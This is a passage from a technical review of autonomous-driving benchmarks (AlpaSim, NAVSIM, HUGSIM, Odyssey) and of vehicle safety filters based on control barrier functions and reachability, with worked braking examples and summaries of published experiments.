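A policy that drove three such scenes, one in each of these ways, would average 0.53. A car can be up to 20% slower than the human without penalty, and it gets no extra credit for going faster. A scrape in the last second scores the same as a violent crash in the first. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* describes the AlpaSim challenge as measuring how long policies can drive without at-fault incidents, but this score doesn't record when an incident happened.

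A car can score zero without doing anything dangerous. Yin and colleagues counted 65 failed scenes out of 441 for Argus, and in 19 of those failures the car only strayed too far from the route. In one of their examples, it then finished the drive without hitting anything or leaving the road.

### Whether NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving

The best evidence for PDMS, the first NAVSIM score, comes from its own paper. The researchers ran 151 planners (37 rule-based and 114 learned) through 396 scenarios in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. They compared each planner's result over 15 seconds of driving with two scores for a single plan, PDMS and nuPlan's own open-loop score, which is based on distance from the human's path. PDMS tracked the closed-loop results better, both overall and within each of the five types of planner.

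This is good evidence that testers should measure what a plan leads to rather than how closely it resembles the human driver's. The evidence is weaker for camera-based policies, because nuPlan gave every planner the true state. The planners also ranged from ones that held their speed to one of the best rule-based planners, and a score that separates such different planners may still be unable to rank policies one point apart. Part of the agreement comes from similar formulas, since PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. Even so, the paper warns that a high PDMS does not always imply a high closed-loop score.

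Two later papers support the general finding. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the two-stage score correlates strongly with closed-loop results in nuPlan, while distance error shows almost no correlation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) finds no correlation between distance error and CARLA's driving score, though it tested only seven policies.

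Gao and colleagues compared camera-based policies across four benchmarks:

| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | PDMS | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
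| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | – | – |

DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers* (2026), has the highest PDMS, at 93.7, but scores only 0.349 in AlpaSim. Lao Siji has a PDMS of 88.5 and scores 0.907 in AlpaSim. The AlpaSim comparison unfairly favors Lao Siji, which was trained in that simulator. Gao and colleagues also used these same 433 test scenes to choose its training recipe, its speed rules and the version they submitted. DrivoR was not trained on AlpaSim's reconstructed images, and Gao and colleagues say that the low scores of such policies reflect the unfamiliar simulator as much as the quality of the planner.

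HUGSIM is a fairer comparison because Gao and colleagues didn't use it for training or selection. Lao Siji still beats DrivoR on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA matches Lao Siji without any closed-loop training. Odyssey is a less fair comparison because 68 of its 100 routes share recordings with Lao Siji's training data, and py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route.

In the table, NAVSIM scores match closed-loop results better than the contrast between DrivoR and Lao Siji suggests. Four of the policies with NAVSIM scores had no closed-loop training. WA-JEPA has the highest EPDMS of the four, followed by DrivoR, AutoVLA and openpilot, and they rank in the same order on HUGSIM and Odyssey. The two policies trained in AlpaSim have lower EPDMS scores than the first three but some of the best closed-loop results. Perhaps NAVSIM can rank policies with similar training but largely fails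 to measure a policy's ability to recover from its own errors, which closed-loop training adds. Four policies are too few to establish this, and openpilot would be expected to rank last because it can't turn at junctions. In AlpaSim, openpilot ranks first of the four, but with the help of Lao Siji's speed rules. Without them it scored 0.245.

Results on Bench2Drive are another reason not to rely on PDMS alone. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, EvaDrive has a higher PDMS than AutoVLA (94.9 versus 89.1) but a lower Bench2Drive driving score (64.96 versus 78.84). But researchers usually train a separate version of a policy for each benchmark, so a policy's two scores may come from different networks.

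### Cars that stall and cars hit from behind

A driving policy can score well on safety metrics because it barely moves. On HUGSIM, openpilot scores best of the seven policies on collision avoidance (0.819) and time to collision (0.792), but it completes only 21.7% of the route on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the good safety scores to its frequent stalling. Openpilot comes last on HUGSIM's overall score, which takes route completion into account.

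If a car starts at rest on a clear road and stays there, AlpaSim would give it zero, but NAVSIM's first score would be 7 / 12 = 0.58, because the car gets full marks for everything except progress.

Collision rates per drive can be misleading for the same reason. In AlpaSim, a version of DrivoR trained with extra synthetic data caused a collision in 3.4% of scenes, against 5.2% for Argus. But it covered only 41.8% of the recorded route on average, against 90.6% for Argus. Argus did better when measured by distance, driving 1.90 kilometres per at-fault collision or departure from the road, against 0.91 for DrivoR.

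Slow cars have the opposite problem under log replay, because recorded traffic can hit them from behind, as often happened to the early version of Argus. AlpaSim doesn't count this as a failure, but the collision cuts the car's progress, so a cautious car hit after covering 40% of the human's distance scores 0.5. In Motional's *2023 nuPlan challenge*, the organisers showed such false collisions and added a test in which other vehicles react to the car ahead.

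Reactive traffic can change how policies rank. On Odyssey, Argus beats another planner, SafeDrive, 48.8 to 44.4 in recorded traffic but loses 47.2 to 48.9 when the traffic reacts. Each test has only 100 scenes, so chance may explain part of the change. In the 2024 NAVSIM study, switching to reactive traffic had little effect on how well PDMS correlated with closed-loop results, but two closely matched policies can swap places while the overall correlation stays the same.

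Excusing every rear-end collision can also hide unnecessary braking. If a policy brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it, the policy isn't at fault under these rules, though such braking would be a serious defect on a real road. To detect this, testers could check whether an attentive driver in the car behind would have had time to stop.

### The same policy on different scenes

Yin and colleagues report an AlpaSim score of 50.4 out of 100 for DrivoR, while Gao and colleagues report the equivalent of 34.9. Both teams tested the released network on the same challenge track, Yin's on 441 scenes and Gao's on 433. The difference in scenes probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because what appears to be the same py123d_garage model scored 78.4 in one paper and 77.4 in the other. A more likely cause is a difference in how the teams connected DrivoR to the simulator, such as how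 they adapted the camera images or which controller followed its plans.

The strongest published scores are therefore hard to rank. Lao Siji's 0.907, or 90.7 out of 100, is higher than the 87.3 that Yin and colleagues report for Argus+, a version of Argus with a larger image encoder. But Gao and colleagues used their test scenes to make design choices for Lao Siji, while Yin and colleagues chose their final network without using benchmark scenes.

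NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) announced on October 22 that the organisers had fixed an error in the scoring software that produced false failures for straying from the route. They re-scored the existing entries, but some published results, including several in the comparison by Yin and colleagues, still come from the old version.

The challenge's private scenes, which come from nine countries for this track, offer a cleaner comparison because teams can't tune their policies on them. The leaderboard for these scenes ranks policies by a capability score instead of the average described above. This score comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability. Lao Siji placed third with a score of 2497. Because results vary between runs, NVIDIA planned an additional run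 for at least the top three teams before choosing the winner.

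## What a safety filter computes

A safety filter has to act while a crash can still be avoided, so it has to calculate what could still happen, even if it knows the true state exactly. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that what could happen depends on the vehicle's speed and orientation and on any moving object nearby, as well as on distance.

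The designer starts with the failure set, which contains the states that count as failed, and a margin function l(x), which gives the signed distance to failure. The filter then needs the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which at least one sequence of commands keeps the car out of the failure set forever.

Suppose a car drives at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead, with no room to steer round it. Its brakes can supply b = 6 m/s². The state consists of the distance d and the speed v, and the margin is l = d. The car needs v² / 2b = 18.75 metres to stop, so 1.25 metres remain. If the brakes act 0.1 seconds late, the car covers another 1.5 metres and ends up 0.25 metres short. It hits the obstacle at only 1.7 m/s, but no command after the delay could have prevented the collision. The margin at the end of the delay was still 18.5 metres, so a filter that monitored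 only the margin would not have detected the danger.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A control barrier function h(x) turns the safe set into a limit on commands. It is non-negative on the set where the car should stay, and in every state of that set some available command must satisfy

- dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

where dh/dt is how fast h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

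Setting h = d doesn't work because d changes at the rate −v, whatever the brakes do at that instant. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) begins with a rule of thumb for following another car, which amounts to h = d − 1.8v. For the braking car at 15 m/s, this rule sets the limit at 27 metres. Keeping to it there would take 15 / 1.8 = 8.3 m/s² of braking, more than the brakes can supply, so no available command satisfies the condition even though the car could easily stop in 27 metres.

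Ames and colleagues therefore built barriers that take limited braking into account. For a stationary obstacle, the idea reduces to subtracting the stopping distance:

- h = d − v² / 2b

They use the same form for lane keeping, with the remaining distance to the edge in place of d and the sideways speed in place of v. If a is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, the condition for the braking car becomes

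- a ≤ −b + α · b · h / v

With α = 1 per second, the limit at 20 metres is −6 + 6 × 1.25 / 15 = −5.5 m/s², so the car has to brake at 5.5 m/s² or harder.

The filter then looks for the command u closest to the nominal policy's command u_nom:

- minimise ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

For many vehicle models, dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) shows that with a single command, the solution is either the nominal command or the limit. At 20 metres, if the policy commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 5.5 m/s². If the policy is already braking at 5.8 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged.

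This calculation assumes that the car does what the model predicts. Alan and colleagues tested the assumption on a heavy truck without a trailer, following a vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. They streamed that vehicle's recorded position and speed to the truck, so it didn't need to detect anything. The filter kept the required distance in simulation but repeatedly broke it on the real truck, because the actual braking lagged behind the command. The two differed by up to 4 m/s².

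They then added a term that makes the filter brake earlier, sized for errors of up to 4.5 m/s². With one setting, the truck kept the required distance in all three runs, with 0.35 metres to spare at the closest point, but its usual following distance grew from 25 metres to about 30. The most cautious setting increased the usual distance to 50 metres, which would be hard to accept in city traffic. The mathematical guarantee for the better setting was weaker than the result, since it still allowed the truck to come 4.38 metres too close.

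### Computing the safe set

A hand-written barrier depends on the designer finding a suitable formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead computes the maximal safe set from the failure set and a model of the car. It uses the safety value function V(x), the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. In discrete time, V satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

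- V(x) = min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

where f(x, u) is the state one step after command u. The smallest margin is either the one the car has now or the smallest one it will have after the best available command. If V(x) is at least zero, the car can still avoid failure.

In the braking-car example, full braking for a 0.1-second step slows the car to 14.4 m/s and leaves 18.53 metres. The car needs 17.28 metres to stop, so the next state has a value of 1.25. Holding speed leads to a value of −0.25. The maximum, 1.25, is smaller than the present margin of 20 metres, so V = 1.25. In this simple case V equals the barrier h above, but a hand-written barrier usually covers only part of the maximal safe set.

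If another driver or a gust of wind can interfere, the equation takes the worst case, with a minimum over the disturbance inside the maximum over the car's commands. A filter built this way protects the car against the most hostile driver the model allows, so the filter can be very cautious in ordinary traffic.

The classical method divides the state space into a grid and updates V at every point until it stops changing. With 100 points per variable, the braking car's two variables need 10,000 points. Six variables need a trillion points, or about four terabytes at four bytes each, and every further variable multiplies this by 100. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at five variables, while Oh and colleagues say the best methods can typically handle at most six. A single car with slipping tyres already has six variables,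 and adding another vehicle adds more.

Below that limit, faster hardware could let a filter recompute its safe set while driving, for example when the road turns wet, instead of relying on one computed in advance. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a four-variable pursuit problem with about a million grid points in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics card. But with the same 31 points per variable, a six-variable problem has 961 times as many points and would take about 15 seconds at the same speed per point.

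### Learning the value function

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by training a neural network to estimate V from simulated driving. Training adjusts the network until its estimates roughly satisfy the Bellman equation. But the equation above is a poor training target because it has more than one solution. For example, if l(x) is never below −100, then V = −100 in every state is a solution, because the minimum is always −100. A network could converge to this solution and classify every state as one where failure is unavoidable.

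*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the usual remedy to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, who added a discount factor. Calling it β keeps it separate from the γ that a filter uses while driving:

- V(x) = (1 − β) · l(x) + β · min{l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u))}

When β is between 0 and 1, each update shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most β times what it was, so only one solution remains. *λ-Reachability* (2026) adds that this solution approaches the original V as β approaches 1.

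The discount also makes V too optimistic, because it mixes in the present margin. With β = 0.992, the value in the Assetto Corsa study described below, and 30 steps per second, the exact solution of the discounted equation for the braking car at 20 metres is about 4.6 metres instead of 1.25. After the 0.1-second delay that makes the crash unavoidable, it is still about 3.1 metres. Raising β to 0.999 reduces the excess from 3.3 metres to about half a metre. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some discounted methods for changing the meaning of the reachable set in this way, and proposes an update that preserves the set's boundary.

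### Switching late or correcting early

A filter can use V in two ways. A last-resort filter passes the policy's commands through unchanged until V reaches zero, then switches to a fallback policy that picks the safest command. A smooth filter makes the smallest correction to the policy's command that satisfies the barrier condition. The table shows what each would do if the car reached the given distance still travelling at 15 m/s and the policy commanded it to hold that speed, again with α = 1 per second.

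| Distance | Smooth filter | Last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | No change | No change |
| 30 m | Brakes at 1.5 m/s² | No change |
| 25 m | Brakes at 3.5 m/s² | No change |
| 20 m | Brakes at 5.5 m/s² | No change |
| 18.75 m | Brakes at 6 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |

The smooth filter starts at 33.75 metres, so it acts more often but more gently. A larger α makes it start later; with α = 5, it would first act at 21.75 metres. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) similarly compares filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre by the set of states in which each stays inactive.

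Last-resort switching gives the policy the most freedom but leaves no room for delay. A filter that checks only the sign of V every 0.1 seconds lets the car hold its speed at 20 metres, where V is 1.25. At the next check V is −0.25, and the car can no longer brake in time. Chen and colleagues avoid this by checking the proposed command as well as the state, and by switching while V is still positive.

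### A condition that needs no model

The smooth filter so far needs a model of the car to predict how h will change. Oh and colleagues wanted to filter commands in Assetto Corsa, whose internal equations they couldn't use. They therefore trained a network to estimate the value of a state and a command together:

- Q(x, u) = min{l(x), V(f(x, u))}

Q(x, u) is the smallest margin the car will have if it carries out u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The best command gives Q(x, u) = V(x).

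In discrete time, the barrier condition limits how much V may fall in one step:

- V(f(x, u)) − V(x) ≥ −α · V(x)

Here α is a fraction between 0 and 1. Writing γ for 1 − α gives V(f(x, u)) ≥ γ · V(x), which still requires the next state. But Q is the smaller of l(x) and V(f(x, u)), so Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x) holds exactly when both of these are at least γ · V(x). The margin l(x) always is, as long as V(x) is not negative, because l(x) ≥ V(x) ≥ γ · V(x). The barrier condition is therefore equivalent to

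- Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

and the filter can check it without predicting the next state. At least one command always passes, because the best one has Q = V. Any command that passes also leads to a state where V is at least zero, so the same reasoning applies at the next step.

In their proof, Oh and colleagues present some of these steps as valid for all states, but the steps fail when V is negative. For example, if V = −1 and γ = 0.7, a command would need a Q of at least −0.7, but the highest available Q is −1. The filter then needs a separate rule, such as handing control to the fallback.

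With γ = 0.7 and steps of 0.1 seconds, V for the braking car at 20 metres may fall from 1.25 to no less than 0.875 in one step, so the filter has to brake at about 4.5 m/s². With γ = 0, the filter could use up the whole reserve in one step. Braking at about 1 m/s² would be enough for that step, but the filter would then have to brake fully until the car stopped.

### The Assetto Corsa study

Oh and colleagues trained their filter in a simulated BMW race car on the Silverstone circuit. The network's input was 133 numbers and no camera images. The numbers included the car's speed, its tyres' slip angles, the distance to the track edge in 11 directions, the curvature ahead, and the position and speed of the nearest opponent. Many of these values covered the last four time steps. The margin was the distance to the track edge or to the nearest opponent, whichever was smaller.

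After each crash, the simulator put the car back on the track at a standstill, where there is little to learn about avoiding failure. A driving program therefore brought it up to speed for up to 25 seconds. The researchers then pushed it towards failure with random commands or the commands that the network rated most dangerous, sometimes at full throttle. Training could begin once Q had fallen below 2. This gave the network many near-failures to learn from, but the method relied on the network's estimate of danger, so states that it wrongly rated safe were less likely to become starting points. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks, mostly because Assetto Corsa runs in real time.

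The filter Oh and colleagues tested differs slightly from the theory. Searching all possible commands for the smallest correction gave unsatisfactory safety, because the learned Q contained errors. Their filter instead compares 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback's, and chooses the one closest to the driver's that passes. They set γ to 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. In a separate test with a driving program, higher values of γ made the drive smoother but changed the commands more.

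The study had 83 participants. The smooth filter assisted 29 of them, a last-resort filter using the same learned Q assisted another 29, and 25 drove without a filter. Everyone drove for five minutes unassisted, ten minutes in their group's condition, and five more minutes unassisted. To control for a placebo effect, the researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session.

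The smooth filter brought failures close to zero. Drivers using it left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall, but the difference in collisions was not statistically significant. Drivers with the smooth filter also left the track and collided less often than drivers with the last-resort filter, but neither difference was statistically significant.

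The collision result is inconclusive. Oh and colleagues had not trained the filter against a hostile opponent that tries to ram the car, because a filter trained that way would never allow overtaking. They also suspect that some unassisted drivers avoided collisions only because they overtook too fast and left the track.

The results for comfort are clearer. Drivers with the smooth filter reported more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than those with the last-resort filter. Compared with unassisted drivers, they were more satisfied and reported no significant loss of control or smoothness. The smooth filter acted for 30.3% of the session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the smooth filter's average change was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305. The average combines changes to steering, throttle and brake, each on a scale from −1 to 1. If it covers only the moments when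 a filter acted, the total correction was almost the same, and the smooth filter mainly spread it over more of the session.

Lap times did not differ significantly. Both assisted groups slowed down when they lost their filter in the last session, while the unassisted group kept improving. This could mean that drivers had come to rely on the filter, but the difference was not significant either.

The study is good evidence that a learned filter can keep inexperienced racers on the track it was trained on. Training and testing used the same car in ideal weather, so the results don't show how well the filter would work on another track or in rain.

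### What a neural network takes away

If V is exact and the model is accurate, a car that starts in the safe set never fails, because some command always passes the test and keeps the car in that set.

This argument fails when the values and the fallback are neural networks. A positive V does not prove that the car can escape, and even if it can, the fallback may not bring it to safety. Passing the test does not ensure that the next state is safe either, because the learned values satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately. The filter may not detect these problems, because it treats the fallback's command as the one with the highest Q. That command therefore passes the test whenever the estimated V is positive, even if the car is about to leave the track.

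Grid methods also contain errors, but a finer grid reduces them, and the result provably converges to the true V. More training does not guarantee convergence for a learned V. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new examples. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees depend on the learned function being valid. They mention statistical checks and formal verification as ways to establish validity, but their own evidence is the low failure rate in the experiment.

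Designers can build some guarantees back into the network. V can never exceed the present margin, so Derajić's networks learn only a non-negative correction, which the filter subtracts from a directly calculated distance. However wrong the correction is, the filter will never classify a state as safe if the car is already touching a known obstacle.

This does not guarantee that the car can stop. In the braking example, the right correction is 18.75 metres. If the network estimated 15 metres, a last-resort filter would let the car hold its speed until it was 15 metres from the obstacle. Even with full braking from there, the car would hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s.

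## Filters that estimate positions and distances from the image

The barrier filters in the previous section use the true state, but a car with a camera has to estimate its distance to the obstacle, its speed and its position in the lane. In the most direct design, a neural network estimates positions and distances from the image, and a barrier function uses these estimates and a known model of the car to determine which commands are allowed.

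### What the guarantee covers

The theory guarantees that the car stays out of the failure set if the estimates match the true state, the car moves as the model predicts, some command within the limits of the brakes and steering always meets the barrier condition, and the filter updates often enough. If the estimates are wrong, the filter may calculate correctly and still allow a command that is unsafe at the car's real position.

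In the braking example, the car travels at 15 m/s and needs 18.75 metres to stop. Suppose the network overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 10%. A last-resort filter brakes when the estimate reaches 18.75 metres, but the true distance is then only 17.05 metres. The car brakes as hard as it can and still hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

The smooth filter with α = 1 is less affected by this error because it starts braking at about 31 metres and keeps updating. A 10% error also shrinks in metres as the car gets closer, so the car has almost stopped by the time it reaches the obstacle. If the estimate were always 1.7 metres too long, the car would hit the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s with the same filter. The effect of an error depends on how it changes during the approach, which an average error doesn't show.

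### A barrier layer inside the network

In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) built this design into a driving network. From the front camera image, the network estimates the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road, the distance along the road to an obstacle, and the obstacle's sideways position. Later layers estimate speed and steering angle, and from these the network derives a proposed acceleration and steering rate. The last layer is a barrier filter, which corrects the proposal by solving a quadratic program.

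Since braking affects the distance to an obstacle only through the car's speed, the layer applies the barrier condition twice. In a simplified form, with h as the distance to the obstacle, it defines a second quantity and limits how fast that may fall:

- h₂ = dh/dt + p₁ · h
- dh₂/dt ≥ −p₂ · h₂

The network uses the image to set two positive numbers, p₁ and p₂, which determine how closely and how quickly the car may approach the obstacle. At 15 m/s, p₁ = 0.4 per second keeps the car at least 37.5 metres away, and staying within that limit requires braking at 6 m/s². With p₁ = 1, the car may come within 15 metres but would then have to brake at 15 m/s², far more than the brakes can supply. The guarantee thus depends on the network producing values that the car can physically follow. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the program may have no solution for unfamiliar inputs, and note that an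 additional constraint could prevent this.

The layer is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in p₁ or p₂ would change the final command, and adjust the barrier along with the rest of the network. This makes the filter less conservative than one with fixed settings, but also less independent, because the network that produces the proposed command also sets how strictly the layer checks it.

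To describe an obstacle, the layer covers it with a large disk and keeps the centre of the car outside. The barrier function is

- b = Δs² + (d − d_obs)² − r²

where Δs is the distance along the road to the obstacle, d and d_obs are the sideways positions of the car and the obstacle, and r is the disk's radius. The designers shift the disk towards the obstacle's side of the lane, which leaves room to pass on the other side. They prefer one large disk to several small ones because it gives a smoother path and the car is less likely to get stuck between disks.

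The layer needs a fixed number of constraints, but the number of obstacles on a road varies. The design therefore sets the number of disks to the largest number of obstacles expected, sorts the obstacles by distance, and places unused disks beside the road, where they help keep the car in its lane. The experiments were simpler, with one obstacle at a time and separate limits for the lane edges.

### Training on 400,000 images and testing in VISTA

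The researchers started with about two hours of real driving recorded in different seasons and weather. They placed the car and an obstacle at random in VISTA, a simulator that shifts recorded images to nearby viewpoints, and had a privileged controller drive the car. The controller planned 20 steps ahead, which is too slow for many real-time systems but fine for producing training data. VISTA generated the camera images along each path, for a full training set of about 400,000 images. The network learned to reproduce the controller's commands and the true positions, speed and steering angle.

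In closed-loop tests in VISTA, they compared three versions:

| Version | Crash rate | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier layer | 0.53 | 0.43 m |
| Barrier layer with estimated positions | 0.28 | 0.55 m |
| Barrier layer with the true obstacle state | 0.03 | 0.61 m |

The layer roughly halved the crash rate, but the car still crashed in 28% of its runs, which is too often to be considered safe. In the third version, the layer received the true obstacle state and the crash rate fell to about 3%. This suggests that the barrier calculation mostly worked and that the errors came mainly from the network's estimates from the image. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the remaining crashes may come from differences between the car model and the simulated car, or from violations of the safety constraint between updates.

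They also grouped the runs by the size of their estimation errors. Crashes generally became more common as errors grew, and large errors in the obstacle's sideways position were especially harmful. If the network puts the obstacle on the wrong side of the lane, the disk is placed there too, and the layer may then steer the car towards the real obstacle. Some groups with large errors contained few runs, so their exact crash rates are uncertain.

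### On a snowy road, with mostly virtual obstacles

The researchers then installed the networks in a full-size Lexus at a rural test site. For safety, most obstacles were virtual cars added to the camera image, positioned with a satellite system accurate to about a centimetre. The networks received only the image. Very few tests used a real parked car.

Snow covered the site, the tyres slipped on ice, and reflected sunlight made the road edges hard to see even for people. In the reported runs, the car stayed on the road better in sharp turns when the network had lane-keeping barriers. With the obstacle barrier, it left more room around an obstacle in one case, and in another it avoided a car that the network without that barrier failed to avoid.

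These runs are good evidence that the system can work on a real car and a real road surface. They are much weaker evidence about errors in locating the other car, which caused most of the simulated crashes, because the other car in these runs was a virtual one in the image. The paper also gives only example paths for the real car, with no crash rate.

### ABNet and the average of several filters

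*ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) combines several barrier layers, called heads. Each head can concentrate on a different part of the image, such as the left or right lane boundary, and the system takes a weighted average of their commands. The average is safe if every head's command is safe, because the barrier condition is linear in the command. In the braking example at 20 metres, the smooth filter requires at least 5.5 m/s² of braking. If one head commands 5.6 m/s² and another 6.0 m/s², any weighted average of the two also meets the requirement.

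In 100 simulated runs in VISTA, ABNet passed the obstacle every time without crashing. A network with a single barrier layer crashed in 3% of runs but passed the obstacle in only 33%, because it usually braked hard and got stuck in front of it. An ordinary network without a barrier crashed in 6% and passed in 94%. Zero and three crashes don't clearly differ with only 100 runs, so the stronger result is that ABNet steered round the obstacle instead of stopping.

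The researchers then added heavy noise to the images. ABNet still had no crashes, while the single trainable layer crashed in 23% of runs and the ordinary network in 31%. A barrier layer with fixed settings crashed in 1% but passed the obstacle in just 37%. This suggests a drawback of trainable barriers, since noise that spoils the proposed command can also loosen the check on it. The ABNet paper attributes the single trainable layer's crashes to badly trained barrier settings.

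ABNet doesn't correct wrong position estimates. Its proof assumes that every head uses the same correct state. If the estimate is wrong, all the heads share the error and averaging can't remove it. The paper lists this dependence on an accurate state, which is hard to obtain from images, as a limitation. The controller takes the state as an input alongside the image, and the noise test disturbed only the images, so I would not take the zero crash rate as evidence that the system tolerates bad position estimates.

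### Making an allowance for measurement error

If engineers know how wrong an estimate can be, they can make the filter stricter by that amount. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term to the barrier condition:

- dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x̂) + ε · (K₁ + K₂ · ‖u‖)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, which the filter also uses to calculate dh/dt, and ε is the largest possible error in that estimate. K₁ and K₂ are limits on how much the terms in the condition can change when the state changes. The allowance grows with the size of the command u, because an error in the estimated state can also cause an error in the command's predicted effect. If the estimation error never exceeds ε and a suitable command always exists, the real system stays in the safe set.

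For the braking car, the simplest allowance is to assume that every estimated distance is 10% too long. The last-resort filter then brakes at an estimated 20.6 metres, which is safe even if the error is that large. If the estimate is correct, the car brakes 1.9 metres earlier than necessary, and if it is 10% too short, 4.2 metres earlier. Allowing for a 30% overestimate would move the braking point to 24.4 metres. In dense traffic, a filter like this would often brake for obstacles that the policy was already handling.

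Finding ε is the harder problem. Training usually reduces a network's average error, but the guarantee requires a limit on the error in every state the car may reach. Dean and colleagues point out this mismatch and use a simplified model in which the error is smaller where there are more training examples nearby. Engineers could then collect more data in states where the filter can tolerate little error. But they may not know which situations lack nearby examples, such as meeting an unfamiliar truck in low sun.

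They tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, using a model trained on 800 images to estimate its position and tilt from a fixed camera. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the stricter filter, which assumed an error limit of ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error during the successful run was 0.201, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later demonstrated the approach on a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera.

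Stricter filters can also fail by being too cautious. If the position estimate is so uncertain that an obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, a filter that requires one command to be safe for every possible position may reject both directions and stop the vehicle in front of the obstacle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares both kinds of failure in simulated drone tests, with 1,000 flights per setting. At the larger of two error levels, drones using an ordinary barrier filter crashed in 17.7% of flights, and those using three filters with different error allowances crashed in 3.8% to 15.7%. Drones using a filter that checked every possible position never crashed, but they ran out of time in 2.0% of flights, and the filter needed about 45 milliseconds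 per decision, compared with half a millisecond for the ordinary filter.

Their own filters had no crashes or timeouts in the same test. These filters use the worst-case position to calculate how the danger will develop, but the best estimate to choose which way to steer. The faster of the two replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which gives up the formal guarantee. On a four-legged robot with faulty position estimates, this version completed all ten runs safely, compared with seven of ten for an ordinary filter. Ten runs each are too few to rule out chance. The researchers also knew how large the errors could be, because they had measured the drift beforehand and added the remaining error themselves.

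Another way to reduce the loss in performance is to vary the allowance. In early tests on small race cars, Borquez and Fisac made the filter more conservative when the driving policy was less confident. It matched the lap times of their most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of their most conservative one in unfamiliar conditions. This works only if the policy's confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions, but a network can be confident even when it is wrong.

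### Predicting the next view from a 3D scene

A filter can also use a 3D reconstruction of its surroundings instead of estimating a separate position for each obstacle. NeRF-CBF, from *Enforcing safety for vision-based controllers via Control Barrier Functions* (Tong, Dawson and Fan, 2022), renders the depth image a robot's camera would capture after each possible command. It measures the distance to the nearest visible surface in that image and rejects any command that would use up too much of the remaining clearance in one step. If it rejects the original command, it tries random commands close to that one.

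In a simulated room, the researchers drove a robot straight at a wall at 1 m/s, and the filter stopped it in time. Checking ten commands took 0.095 seconds, just fast enough for ten decisions a second. The test covered only one room. The method doesn't account for errors in the reconstruction and can't protect against anything outside the camera's view.

*SAFER-Splat* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting and doesn't need to render an image for each command. It treats every coloured blob in the reconstruction as a solid ellipsoid and calculates the drone's distance from it. Each ellipsoid adds a barrier condition, but the program can discard about 99.9% of these conditions because others are stricter. It built the map during the flight from images, depth measurements and the drone's estimated position. With 150,000 to 300,000 ellipsoids, it made 15 decisions a second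 on a desktop computer linked to the drone by Wi-Fi.

In three real environments, a pilot repeatedly tried to fly the drone into obstacles and never succeeded. The drone sometimes crossed the filter's safety limit by a few millimetres, which the researchers attribute to the drone's flight controller. *Splat-CBF* (2026) combined the many conditions into one and cut the computing time in its tests from 63.8 milliseconds to 1. The robot stayed safe in 99.5% of cases with either filter, but it reached the goal in 93.3% of cases with Splat-CBF and 88.5% with SAFER-Splat.

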